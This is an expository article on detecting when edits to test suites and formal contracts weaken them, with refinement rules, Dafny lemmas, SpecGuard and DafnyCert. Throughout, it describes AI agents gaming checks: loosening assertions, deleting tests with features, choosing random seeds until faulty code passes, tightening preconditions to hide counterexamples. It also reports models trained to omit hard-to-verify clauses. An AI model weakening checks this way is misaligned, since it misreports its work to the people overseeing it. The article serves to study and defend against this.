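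The comparison can be extended by giving each program a probability of passing. An edit then weakens a test if it raises this probability for at least one program and lowers it for none. Adding automatic retries weakens a test under this definition. If the runner repeats a failed test up to twice and accepts any pass, the probability rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% for a program that fails half the time, and stays at zero for a program that always fails.

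Measuring these probabilities can take thousands of runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran 62 flaky tests 10,000 times each and found a median failure probability of about 0.0009. A test with that probability has a 91% chance of passing 100 runs in a row, and a tool would need about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Three of the tests failed in at least 99% of runs, so a developer who ran them once would probably have thought they were broken rather than flaky.

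*Assurances in Software Testing* distinguishes random behaviour from flakiness caused by data left over from earlier tests. For leftover data, it recommends starting every test from the same state. For random inputs, a programmer can fix the random seed, the number from which the tool generates its inputs. The range test then gives the same result on every run of a deterministic program, but it also checks the same few hundred pairs each time. An agent that can edit the seed could try different values until a faulty program passes.

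## Where strength and legitimacy come apart

Some edits that weaken a test suite are legitimate, and some that keep all the old requirements are not. If a project automatically accepted every edit where the new suite refines the old one and rejected every edit where the new suite is weaker, it would therefore misjudge some of them.

### Tests for features that no longer exist

Deleting a test usually weakens the suite, but many deleted tests could no longer run because they used code that had been removed. Under this rule, a developer who deletes such a test is probably hiding a fault. In *Understanding Myths and Realities of Test-Suite Evolution*, Pinto, Sinha and Orso (2012) compared 88 versions of six Java programs and found 2,541 deleted tests. When they ran each deleted test on the new version of its program, 1,594 failed, more than 92% of them because they used a class or method that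 no longer existed and so did not compile.

The remaining failures are more suspicious, since those tests could still run and someone might have deleted them to avoid a repair. Pinto and colleagues examined 30 of them at random and found that all 30 were obsolete. One came from the charting library JFreeChart, which had treated years before 1900 as invalid. The test checked that the year before 1900 was "null". The next version accepted earlier years, so the developers deleted the test. This weakened the suite, but a correct program would have failed the old test.

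The other 947 deleted tests still passed on the new version. Most had probably been moved to another file or renamed, which a comparison by name counts as a deletion.

Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha, in *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications*, later removed such cases by hand. In the same six projects they confirmed 7,326 deleted tests, of which 91.4% were obsolete because developers had deleted the code under test. Another 1.6% failed, but these were placeholders written to fail. The last 7% still passed. Deleting a fifth of those reduced code coverage, and no new test in the same commit made up for it. These deletions make up about 1.4% of the total, and almost all of them were in one project.

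Projects do remove features on purpose. *Recommending and Release Planning of User-Driven Functionality Deletion for Mobile Apps* (2024) cites a survey of 1,519 open-source Android apps, 39.8% of which dropped part of their user interface in at least one release. But these studies call a test "obsolete" if the code it tested no longer exists. If an agent cannot make a refund function work and deletes both the function and its tests, the tests meet that definition too. The deletion is legitimate only if someone wanted the refund function removed.

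### Contracts that people weakened

People who write formal contracts also weaken them. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) followed 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java through more than 7,700 revisions. Programmers changed the body of a function far more often than its contract. When they did change contracts, they added clauses slightly more often than they removed them. The difference was statistically significant for preconditions but not for invariants.

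Estler and colleagues count an added clause as a strengthening because no tool can compare the strength of contracts exactly in every case. When they inspected 277 changes by hand, they found only 11 misclassified. But the measure applies to each part of a contract separately, so an added precondition clause counts as a strengthening even though it weakens the contract as a whole.

In their example, a class stores a list of measurements, and the second revision adds the clause `d >= 0` to the precondition of the method that stores a new one. A refinement check would report a weakening, since the method no longer guarantees anything when it is called with a negative number. The programmer may still be right to add the clause, for instance if the measurements are lengths. Developers on several of these projects actively supported formal specification, and a rule against all weakening would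 have blocked every such addition.

### Tests that ask for too much

A test can also require something nobody wanted. In MIT's example from the first section, a search function may return any position of a repeated value, but a test accepts only the first. Loosening that test to accept any of the value's positions makes the suite weaker but correct.

Tests of random behaviour often need to be loosened too. Suppose a shop's program should offer each customer a coupon with a 50% chance. A test simulates 1,000 customers and requires between 480 and 520 coupons. The number of coupons has a standard deviation of about 16, so a correct program fails this test in about one run in five. If a programmer widens the range to between 440 and 560, a correct program fails in about one run in 8,000.

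This weakening raises the pass rate of a faulty program that gives coupons to 53% of customers from 27% to 97%. The programmer could instead simulate 10,000 customers and allow between 4,800 and 5,200 coupons. A correct program would then fail about once in 16,000 runs, and the faulty one would pass only about 2% of the time. The resulting test is incomparable with the original, because it passes the correct program more often and the faulty one less often. It is also better than the purely weakened test, so a reviewer who agrees that the test needs to change should still consider how to change it.

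### Added tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests never weakens a suite, so the simple rule would accept any addition. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *SWE-ABS* how this goes wrong. They strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, because agents could pass the original tests with incorrect fixes. In one task, a program had to give another program a database password as text. The original test used only text passwords, and 25 incorrect fixes passed it but failed an added test with a numeric password.

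GPT-5 wrote the added tests after seeing the issue, the original tests and the developers' own fix (the reference patch), so the tests might require details of that patch. Yu and colleagues therefore had the model look for such tests and generalise them. They also loosened tests that rejected alternative patches that a majority of three models had judged equivalent to the reference patch. Both steps deliberately weakened the tests, which was justified because a test should not reject a valid fix for differing from the reference patch.

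Even so, when they inspected the results by hand, they found that 53 of the 500 tasks still had tests tied to the reference patch. One task concerned pytest, a Python testing tool, which crashed when it tried to display certain binary values. The developers' fix converted the values to printable text and limited that text to 42 characters. The issue never mentioned a limit, and the conversion function's default is 240. One of the added tests still required at most 42 characters, so it would reject a fix that stopped the crash but kept the default.

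After correcting the 53 tasks, Yu and colleagues rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Most of these rejections, 1,683, came from the other 447 tasks. Strengthening the tests was therefore usually right, but a refinement check would not have distinguished the numeric-password test from the 42-character test. Yu and colleagues found the bad tests by reading them and describe detecting them automatically as an open problem.

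A patch can differ from the reference patch and still be correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. They distinguish between behaving differently from the reference and violating the requirement, because two correct patches may return different permitted results or treat unspecified inputs differently. Deciding whether a difference is a violation takes a judgement about the requirement.

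Tests written without the specification are especially likely to require the wrong behavior. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave a model a short description of a function and had it write the same number of tests with and without a list of the function's exact rules. The tests written without the rules rejected 33% of correct programs, while those written with them rejected none. In one example, a test written without the rules required the duration "1h 0m 0s" where the correct output was "1h". Haeri and Ghelichi chose descriptions that left out awkward cases, so the 33% is not an estimate for ordinary projects. On algorithmic tasks with complete descriptions, the list made no difference.

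The old suite may contain mistakes, and an edit that refines it preserves them. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) looked at 52 failing builds in which a repair tool got the tests to pass by deleting code. In nine of them, the cause was a faulty test. One project had just added an instruction that trims the program's output, and the tool made the test pass by removing it.

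### A perfect mutation score for the wrong price

Programmers can measure how sensitive a test suite is with mutants, copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate change. A suite is more sensitive when more mutants fail its tests, but a sensitive suite can still be wrong.

Suppose that `apply_discount` still contains its bug and passes its only two tests, the error test and the range test. An agent asked to improve the suite runs the function with a price of 200 and a percentage of 10, gets 20, and adds a test that requires 20, so the new suite refines the old one.

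The last line of the buggy function is `return price * percent / 100`. Replacing either operator with one of the other three basic arithmetic operators gives six mutants, which return 200.1, 199.9, 0.2, 200,000, 2,100 and 1,900 for the tested input. The new test rejects all six, but it also rejects the repaired function, which returns 180. The mutants show whether the test detects changes to the current program, and here the current program is wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi hid the code from their test writers because, they note, a model given buggy code tends to treat the bug as intended.

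The SWE-ABS tests had the same weakness. Yu and colleagues used mutants of the reference patch to find gaps in the tests, which raised the number of tasks with stronger tests from 198 to 251. But the 53 tasks with overly narrow tests remained after that stage.

### A rule that starts from the change request

The simple rule fails because it compares the new specification with all of the old one. A better rule first removes the requirements that the change request revokes, then requires the new specification to refine what is left. A request to drop a feature removes only that feature's requirements. The full comparison still applies to a bug fix, which revokes nothing.

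To apply this rule, a project has to divide its specification into parts that it can revoke separately. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, provide a suitable definition. They treat a contract as a set of requirement atoms, where an atom is the smallest behaviour that someone can add, revoke and test independently. Each atom records where it applies, for which inputs, what an observer should see, and whether the behaviour is required or forbidden. If M is the current set, D the atoms that a request revokes and A the atoms that it adds, the new set is

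(M \ D) ∪ A,

that is, M without D, together with A. The rule requires the new specification to refine M \ D.

Take the request that no discount may exceed 15 francs. The old contract of `apply_discount` used one formula for all percentages up to 100, so it needs splitting:

| Input | Required result | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| percentage up to 100, discount at most 15 francs | price less the percentage | kept |
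| percentage up to 100, discount above 15 francs | price less the percentage | revoked |
| percentage up to 100, discount above 15 francs | price less 15 francs | added |
| percentage above 100 | an error | kept |

The split matters because an agent that treated the whole formula as revoked could charge any price for a 100-franc shirt at 10% off, even though the cap doesn't affect that sale.

For the exact-value test, the uncapped discount is 20 francs, so the old requirement of 180 belongs to the revoked row and the agent may change it to 185. If the agent also deletes the error test, the rule rejects the edit, because the request doesn't cover percentages above 100. If the request had been to fix the original bug, no row would be revoked, so changing "equals 180" to "is not None" would fail the comparison.

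The rule still allows some weakened tests. Once the cap revokes "equals 180", replacing that test with "is not None" also passes, because none of the kept requirements depends on this input. FlowAgent's proposal of "greater than 2" for a count that had changed from 2 to 3 would also pass. To prevent this, the new specification must refine the added requirements as well as the kept ones.

Refinement in this direction sets only a minimum on what the new suite must require. An agent can still add the 42-character limit or the test for 20 francs. Preventing such additions takes a comparison in the other direction, in which the intended contract, (M \ D) ∪ A, must refine every test in the new suite. Every expectation must then follow from something the project has asked for. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) instructs the model that writes tests not to write one unless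 it can cite the clause of the specification that requires the behaviour.

Over-specified tests and tight tolerances can enforce behavior that no change request revokes, because it was never required. For example, the search function never had to return the first position. If M consists of whatever the old tests checked, the rule will reject a correction to the test. The programmer must either point to a written contract that permits the other positions or ask for the test to be corrected as a separate change.

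### When nobody edits the tests

A suite that nobody edits refines itself, so the simple rule always accepts it. But a change request may require edits that the agent never makes. Shang and colleagues, whose test of seven agent configurations appeared in the first section, distinguish three situations after a change to the program:

- breaking tests no longer compile or run successfully;
- stale tests still pass but no longer check the changed behaviour properly;
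- missing tests are those that the new behaviour needs and the suite lacks.

The change to jsoup's output layout, described in the first section, produced all three. It broke some tests. Another test, `unwrap`, passed with either layout because it removed all line breaks before comparing. The developers rewrote it to compare the formatted output. They also added a test for several indentation cases that no existing test covered.

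The agents' overall F1 score for finding the tests that needed work was between 45.7% and 49.4% in all seven configurations, compared with about 36% for stale tests alone. Even an exhaustive search for tests that depend on the changed code found only 66% of the affected tests. Shang and colleagues scored the agents against the developers' own edits, so an agent loses points if it updates a different test that would have served equally well. Still, a project cannot assume that an agent will find every place where the added requirements belong.

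Under Wu, Wang and colleagues' scheme, withdrawing a requirement does not forbid the old behaviour. If the shop no longer requires an error for percentages above 100, a function that still raises one is acceptable unless the request says it must stop. A request to remove something therefore often needs a new test that fails while the old behaviour remains. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) examined 63 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the developers' fix deleted meaningful code, and selected the most important deletion in each. In 39 of the tasks, none of the listed visible tests covered that deletion. For such tasks, its method generates a test that fails if the old code is still there.

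### Who decides what a request revokes

One objection is that the rule still requires someone to decide which requirements a request revokes, which is the hard part. If the agent decides this itself, it can revoke any requirement that is inconvenient.

Agents can also honestly misread a request. SpecPath tests this by giving an agent the same final requirements through different conversations. In one task, a program that looks up secrets, such as passwords, must raise an error if a required secret is missing and return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. One version of the conversation states both rules at once. Another first asks for different behaviour, then replaces it with these rules. In one run of the second version, the agent kept the earlier behaviour for required secrets.

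Wu, Wang and colleagues ran fourteen agent configurations on five such tasks. The average success rate was nearly the same for the direct request (78.8%) and for the four other versions (78.7%). But in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded on the direct request, it failed on at least one of the others, so one correct run is poor evidence that an agent will read the next request correctly. The result doesn't prove that the order of the requests caused the failures, because chance may account for much of it. If every run failed independently 21% of the time, agents would have failed at least once in four attempts in about 62 of the 100 cases.

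People also need clear requests to know which requirements still apply. Two reviewers independently identified these requirements in each of 25 conversations. Four conversations had to be rewritten because they repeated only some of the rules, which could suggest that the rest had been dropped. After the revision, both reviewers recovered the intended requirements from all 25. A sensible default for the repaired rule is that any requirement a request doesn't mention stays in force.

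Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, automate part of the decision. Their system trusts the written task description and treats the tests as possibly wrong. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a function in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean, with instructions not to repair or judge them.
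3. It connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether the function gives the result that each test expects.

If a result differs, Lean certifies that no program can both behave like the function and pass the test. For the capped discount, the function would return 185 for a price of 200 and a percentage of 10. The old test requires 180, so the system would report a conflict, and a reviewer could treat that test as revoked. Hiding the tests in the first step prevents a bad test from influencing the specification used to check it.

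Biyani and Dvijotham evaluated the system on SWE-bench tasks with tests altered as in *ImpossibleBench*:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Model judging directly |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict certified by Lean | 51.1% | none |
| Conflict wrongly reported as absent | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The system misses far fewer conflicts than a model that only gives its opinion, mainly because it can decline to answer. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, 72.8%, which includes conflicts that the system found by running the specification but could not certify. When the system received both the original and the altered tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's certified share rose to 67.0%. This figure is more relevant to a tool that reviews test edits, because such a tool always has both versions. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in GitHub projects,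 the system reported nine and certified eight.

A certificate proves that the two translations conflict, but either translation may be wrong. In a manual audit, Biyani and Dvijotham judged 52 of 60 certificates faithful to the original task and tests. The method covers only behaviour describable as inputs and resulting values, which excludes effects such as overwriting a file. If the description doesn't settle what a test checks, the correct answer is "no verdict".

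SpecGuard would not flag the edit to "is not None", because a function that returns 185 passes that test. SpecGuard can detect old tests that contradict a request and new tests that require the wrong behavior. A refinement check is still needed to find new tests that require too little.

### Averages that hide the protected cases

Proving refinement for everything a request leaves in force may be impractical, so a project may want to measure how much of the old behaviour survives. Rehan's TDAD does this for prompts instead of programs. A coding agent rewrites the instructions of another AI agent, such as a customer support agent, until that agent passes a set of visible tests. When the specification changes, the coding agent starts from the old instructions and sees only the new visible tests. Rehan then runs hidden tests of old behaviours that the change should have preserved.

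In the successful runs, the agents passed 97% of these tests on average but only 78% of the hidden tests for the new specification, so they were better at preserving old behaviour than adding new behaviour. The visible tests had caught between 86% and 100% of deliberately faulty instructions, which again shows that a suite can catch most mutants and still leave important behaviour untested.

Refinement would not accept 97%, because it requires every remaining behaviour to be preserved. The missing 3% could be minor wording or the rule that the support agent must verify a customer's identity before cancelling an order. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) analyses this problem for rules that monitor a running system. For example, a hospital rule might require staff to record an intervention within a set time for at least 92% of low-blood-oxygen alerts. An AI system may propose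 revisions to the rule as hospital conditions change, but the hospital wants to protect certain alerts.

Lanotte first protects the text of the rule. The revised rule applies if the protected condition *or* a new condition holds, and it requires the protected response *and* any new one. This prevents a revision from dropping the protected alerts, and it resembles how Eiffel combines an inherited contract with a new one. However, the average success rate can still mislead. Suppose a revision adds many easy cases, so that the rule covers 1,000 alerts, 40 of them protected. If staff respond in time to the other 960 but to none of the protected ones, the success rate is 96% and the revised rule appears to work.

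Lanotte therefore requires separate statistical evidence for all cases and for the protected cases alone, using only data collected after the AI system has chosen its revision. In synthetic experiments, the misleading average arose without any attempt to deceive, because the AI system ranked its proposals by overall success rate and did not receive the rate for protected cases.

Separate evidence takes longer to collect. In a simple calculation for a single decision, 36 protected alerts without a failure give 95% confidence that the success rate is above 92%. At 40 protected alerts per 1,000, the hospital would need to observe about 900 alerts before it could adopt the revision. A software team has an easier task if deterministic tests cover its protected behaviours, such as the error for a 120% discount, because it can list those tests by name and require each to pass.

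## Proving that a new contract implies the old one

A tool that compares two contracts has to establish P ⇒ P′ and (P ∧ Q′) ⇒ Q for every input at once, so it can't just try examples. Most such tools use an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data and looks for values that make it true. To prove an implication, the tool asks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. The solver can answer in three ways:

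| Solver's answer | What it means for the implication |
|---|---|
| no such values exist | proved |
| here are such values | refuted, with the values as a counterexample |
| unknown | neither, because the solver gave up or ran out of time |

For instance, when FlowAgent proposed replacing "equals 2" with "greater than 2", the solver would search for a number that is greater than 2 but not equal to 2. It could return 3, which shows that the new contract does not imply the old one.

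### The discount contract in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language in which contracts are part of the program. Its verifier translates the code and contracts into an intermediate language called Boogie, which produces formulas for an SMT solver such as Z3. The old contract of `apply_discount` looks like this in Dafny:

```dafny
datatype Result = Amount(value: real) | Error

predicate OldPre(price: real, percent: real) {
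  price >= 0.0 && percent >= 0.0
}

predicate OldPost(price: real, percent: real, r: Result) {
  if percent <= 100.0
  then r == Amount(price - price * percent / 100.0)
  else r == Error
}
```

Suppose an agent keeps the precondition and loosens the postcondition so that any amount between 0 and the price will do:

```dafny
predicate NewPre(price: real, percent: real) {
  OldPre(price, percent)
}

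predicate NewPost(price: real, percent: real, r: Result) {
  if percent <= 100.0
  then r.Amount? && 0.0 <= r.value <= price
  else r == Error
}
```

Each of the two conditions of the refinement rule becomes a lemma, a statement that Dafny has to prove. The empty braces mean that the programmer gives no hints.

```dafny
lemma Coverage(price: real, percent: real)
  requires OldPre(price, percent)
  ensures NewPre(price, percent)
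{}

lemma Results(price: real, percent: real, r: Result)
  requires OldPre(price, percent)
  requires NewPost(price, percent, r)
  ensures OldPost(price, percent, r)
{}
```

Dafny proves `Coverage` but not `Results`. Its error message states only that it could not prove the lemma, which might mean that the lemma is false or that the solver gave up. A counterexample settles the matter, and Dafny can check one:

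```dafny
lemma Counterexample()
  ensures OldPre(200.0, 10.0)
  ensures NewPost(200.0, 10.0, Amount(20.0))
  ensures !OldPost(200.0, 10.0, Amount(20.0))
{}
```

The buggy function returns exactly this result. The check is easy because it contains only constants. `Results` is harder because it multiplies two unknowns, `price` and `percent`. Solvers are much less reliable on products of unknowns than on sums, and for whole numbers, no procedure can decide every formula of this kind.

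Neither lemma rules out a contract that no program can satisfy, so feasibility needs a separate check. The simplest check is to verify the agent's program against the new contract as well.

A programmer can also make the comparison without lemmas. When Dafny verifies a method that calls another method, it uses only the called method's contract and ignores its code. The programmer can therefore give the old contract to a method whose only statement calls a method with the new contract:

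```dafny
method OldDiscount(price: real, percent: real) returns (r: Result)
  requires OldPre(price, percent)
  ensures OldPost(price, percent, r)
{
  r := NewDiscount(price, percent);
}
```

Dafny must prove at the call that the old precondition implies the new one, and at the end that the new postcondition implies the old one. It also checks which data `NewDiscount` may change, so this version would catch an edit that let the function overwrite the shop's price list.

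### Refinement modules

Dafny's syntax can also rule out some weakenings in advance. *Programming Language Features for Refinement* (Koenig and Leino, 2016) describes how one module, a named group of declarations, can refine another. The refining module starts as a copy of the original and may add to it. In the paper's example, module A has a method `Max` that takes two integers and guarantees a result no smaller than either, so `Max(10, 20)` could return 1,000. Module B adds the postcondition that the result equals one of the inputs, which lets Dafny prove that `Max(10, 20)` is 20. When Dafny verifies B, it doesn't repeat the checks it already made for A.

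A refining module can add postconditions but not remove them. Koenig and Leino note that weakening a precondition would also be sound, but the Dafny they describe has no syntax for it. A programmer therefore couldn't use a refining module to make `apply_discount` accept negative percentages, although that edit strengthens the contract. The cap on discounts can't be expressed as a refinement either, because it contradicts the original postcondition.

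If a team put the approved contract in module A and let an agent write only module B, the agent could not loosen the contract. The team would need other means to keep the agent from editing A, because Koenig and Leino designed the feature for a single developer who controls both modules and may change A whenever a later stage requires it.

### Rewarding a model for stronger contracts

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) used the two implications to train language models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters to write Dafny contracts for existing code. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a reference contract for each program.

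After some initial training on examples, the models practised by trial and error. In one arrangement, a model earned a reward if its output compiled and another if Dafny could verify the code against the contract. A second arrangement added a reward if the contract was at least as strong as the reference. The largest model had these results on 512 programs that it had not seen in training:

| Training | Contract verified | At least as strong as the reference |
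|---|---|---|
| examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| reward for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

When Yan and colleagues rewarded models for verification alone, the share of verified contracts rose by about 30 percentage points, but the share that matched the reference rose by only 3. They found that the models had learned to omit clauses that were hard to verify. For the smallest model, the share of verified contracts rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, while the share at least as strong as the reference rose from 18.0% to 20.7%.

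One program searches a square grid for the letter "p". The reference contract requires the program to return a position that contains the letter. The model rewarded only for verification wrote a contract that requires each coordinate to lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, which accepts almost any answer. The model rewarded for strength wrote one that also covers grids without the letter, for which the program returns (−1, −1).

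Yan and colleagues present this last contract as strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, it allows the result (−1, 0) for any grid, because one of its clauses applies only if both coordinates are −1 and the other only if neither is. The reference forbids that result. The verifier may have accepted the contract as stronger because Yan and colleagues inserted the implications back into the program before verifying them, which let it use the fact that the code never returns such a pair. If so, some of the 55.3% may also be weaker than their references.

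A tool that reviews contract edits should compare the old and new contracts without using the code. The current program may satisfy both contracts even if one is weaker, just as it may pass two tests when one is weaker.

### Java, C and Python

OpenJML verifies Java code against JML contracts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Agentic Model Checking* to check contracts written by language models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system wrote contracts that OpenJML could fully verify for 112 of 120 benchmark programs, and an earlier system, SpecGen, managed 116. These figures count programs whose code meets the written contract, so a weak contract can count as a success. To compare two JML contracts, a programmer could write a Java method like `OldDiscount` that has the old contract and whose body is a single call to a method with the new one.

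Researchers at Microsoft built SymDiff, a tool that compares two versions of a C program. *Differential Assertion Checking* (Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues, 2013) describes one use of it, which is to keep the assertions fixed and look for an input on which the old version passes them and the new version fails. The method combines both versions into one program, which a standard verifier can then check using automatically generated invariants that relate the two versions' loops and procedures. Programmers don't need a complete contract, because the method ignores inputs on which both versions fail.

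A weakened test reverses this problem, because the assertions change and the program may not. The same technique could apply both assertions to the same arbitrary result and look for a value that the new assertion accepts and the old one rejects.

Microsoft's *SymDiff differential program verifier* page offers front ends for C and Boogie, so a team that uses another language would need a translator into Boogie. The newest talk listed on the page is from April 2018.

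*Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) extends SymDiff to find which statements a change affects. On 322 real changes, the affected set was 35% smaller on average than with a standard analysis that ignores what the changed code means. The paper also shows why a tool shouldn't compare functions one at a time. In its example, a function that prints part of a version number is identical in both versions, but its caller now passes a different character to end the line. An agent could do the same with `check_price`, the shared helper that compares a discounted price with an expected value, by leaving the helper alone and changing the values that the tests pass to it. The comparison therefore has to start from each test.

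CrossHair does a similar job for Python. Its `diffbehavior` command, described on CrossHair's *The Details* page, uses an SMT solver to look for an input on which two functions behave differently. In the page's example, two functions should each remove one element from a list, but given the list [9, 0] and position −1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into [9, 9, 0]. A programmer can also compare an edited function with the last committed version by checking out a clean copy of the repository.

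To compare two oracles in this way, we can write each as a function that takes a result and returns true or false:

```python
def old_oracle(result: Optional[int]) -> bool:
    return result == 180

def new_oracle(result: Optional[int]) -> bool:
    return result is not None
```

A result of 20 distinguishes the old oracle from the new one, because only the new one accepts it. A result that only the old oracle accepts would show that the edit had added a requirement. With the update to "equals 185", each oracle accepts some results that the other rejects.

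If CrossHair finds no difference, the functions may still differ. In its documentation's example of a successful refactoring, CrossHair prints "No differences found" with the number of attempts (15) and a suggestion to try for longer. CrossHair works best on small, deterministic functions with type annotations. It runs the code it compares, so programmers have to be careful with functions that have side effects.

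If a programmer configures CrossHair to treat all errors as the same behaviour, it will miss a change from `ValueError` to `DiscountError` that Liskov and Wing's exception rule forbids.

Prices cause a further difficulty because the Dafny lemmas use exact real numbers, while Python normally rounds fractions to floating-point numbers. According to CrossHair's *Changelog*, the tool originally treated floating-point numbers as exact and now sometimes accounts for rounding, but this is often slow or "impossibly slow". CrossHair is still under development, and the newest release listed is 0.0.107.

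### Does the contract fix one output?

All these comparisons measure the new contract against the old one. If the old contract allowed almost any result, a new one can refine it and still allow wrong results. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, instead measure a contract on its own, by the number of outputs it allows for each input that meets its precondition:

- strong: exactly one output for every such input;
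- weak: more than one output for at least one such input.

Vacuous contracts, and those that allow no output for some covered input, form separate categories.

Their tool produces a certificate, a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. To certify that a contract is strong, the tool generates a method that calls the original method twice with equal inputs, then has Dafny prove that the outputs are equal. The proof relies only on the contract, so it covers every program that satisfies the contract.

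A certificate of weakness contains a second program that also satisfies the contract and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. One method in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its contract, which the source benchmark had labelled strong, requires only that the result is at least 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. The tool replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, which Dafny also accepted.

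The two ways of measuring strength give different information about edits to the discount contract:

| Edit | New contract refines the old one | New contract fixes one output |
|---|---|---|
| Require an error for negative percentages | yes | yes |
| Cap the discount at 15 francs | no | yes |
| Allow any amount from 0 to the price | no | no |
| Require the amount of the discount as the result | no | yes |
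| Add "percent = 50" to the precondition | no | yes |

A refinement check flags both the cap and the loosened formula. Counting the outputs allowed for each input separates them, because the cap still leaves only one correct price. But counting doesn't flag the wrong formula, which also allows only one output, or the narrower precondition, because the count includes only inputs that the contract still covers. A detector would therefore need the refinement check to find suspicious edits, and could use the number of outputs to help sort them.

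A contract can also be weak for good reason. For example, a search function may be allowed to return any position of a repeated value. Silva and colleagues point out that if a task has only one right answer, a certificate of weakness proves that the contract misses part of the task. A strong contract may still require the wrong answer.

The tool automatically certified 3,570 (91.3%) of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, completed certificates for 336 of the rest, and people completed the last four by hand. Of all the contracts, 587 were strong and 3,323 were weak.

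Many of the benchmarks' labels were wrong. Among the VeriEquivBench files that contain a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labelled strong (70.2%) were weak. A language model had written one version meant to be strong and another meant to be weak. Each label records only which version the contract was; nobody had assessed the contracts first. Silva and colleagues examined ten contracts that were labelled weak but certified strong, and in five cases the version meant to be strong had no postcondition.

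In Dafny-Synthesis, people judged each contract against a description of the task, and 19 of the 185 contracts labelled strong were weak. This is a better indication of how often a human reviewer misses a gap in a short contract.

### Finding gaps by changing the code or the contract

The `result := 0` program is a mutant of the original. DafnyCert gets its mutants from *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025), an earlier tool built to look for weak contracts. It makes small changes to the code but not the contract, then checks whether Dafny still accepts the program. In the paper's example, a method returns the elements that two arrays have in common. The mutant deletes the block that collects them, so the method always returns an empty list, but Dafny still accepts it. The contract requires every returned element to be in both arrays, but doesn't require every shared element to be returned.

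Amaral and colleagues ran the tool with 40 kinds of change on 794 Dafny programs. They inspected 284 of the mutants that Dafny accepted and found five weak contracts, about one for every 241 lines of code. Dafny accepts many mutants because the change doesn't affect what the program does, and someone has to separate these from the mutants that reveal weak contracts.

DafnyCert avoids this manual work by running the mutant and the original on the same inputs and accepting only a difference in output. Without that difference, the number of surviving mutants is a poor guide to a contract's strength. For 324 methods, the tool had a mutation score but no certificate. Among these, 61 of the 72 strong contracts had at least one surviving mutant, and 21 weak contracts had none.

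IronSpec, another tool for Dafny, changes the contract and keeps the code. If the program still satisfies a stronger version, the original contract required less than the program does. Amaral and colleagues report that this technique found two faults in the contracts of 14 methods. Silva and colleagues report that all of IronSpec's techniques together found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and that each bug let through an incorrect program. A stronger contract that passes is not always worth adopting, because it may require something that the program happens to do but nobody needs.

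Gaps like these also occur in large verified systems. Silva and colleagues describe an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet executed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When the study's researchers disabled the code that filtered out repeated requests, the system still passed verification.

The same kind of certificate could show that an edit weakened a contract. For the edit that allows any amount between 0 and the price, the certificate could contain the buggy `apply_discount`, with a price of 200 and a percentage of 10. Running the program on this input shows that it violates the old contract. It is not enough that Dafny fails to verify the program against the old contract, because the solver may have missed a proof.

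### When an agent tightens a precondition

A counterexample gives an agent a reason to edit the contract. If Dafny rejects the buggy `apply_discount` because of its result at 10%, the agent can add "percent = 50" to the precondition. The buggy formula gives the correct result at 50%, so the counterexample disappears.

Sun and colleagues address this problem in BMC-Agent, a system in which language models write contracts for code that has none. A bounded model checker then tests each function against its contract by examining every execution up to a fixed length, and returns a concrete failing case if it finds one.

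Their example is a C function, `read_u32`, that combines four bytes into a number without checking that four bytes are available. The agent first writes a precondition that the data pointer is not null. The model checker finds a failing case in which a non-null pointer points to fewer than four readable bytes. The agent then tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the check passes.

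This edit is reasonable if every caller already checks the length of its data. If some caller doesn't, the edit hides a bug. The model checker can't distinguish the two situations, because it examines the function without its callers. Sun and colleagues therefore set four conditions for adding a clause to a precondition:

- effective: the clause excludes the failing case;
- satisfiable: at least one input still meets the precondition;
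- non-deleting: if the clause excludes other failing cases, separate checks have shown those to be spurious too;
- justified: no known caller can call the function in a way that violates the clause.

The clause "percent = 50" is effective and satisfiable, but it is not justified if any caller passes 10. The clause "percent ≤ 100" would be justified if every known caller rejected larger percentages before calling the function.

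BMC-Agent enforces these conditions only in part. It uses a solver to check the known callers, but it can't fully check the third condition because the clause may exclude failing cases that the model checker never reported. In a run on 600 functions from an operating system written largely with AI help, BMC-Agent went through 611 rounds of revision and rejected 95 proposed changes.

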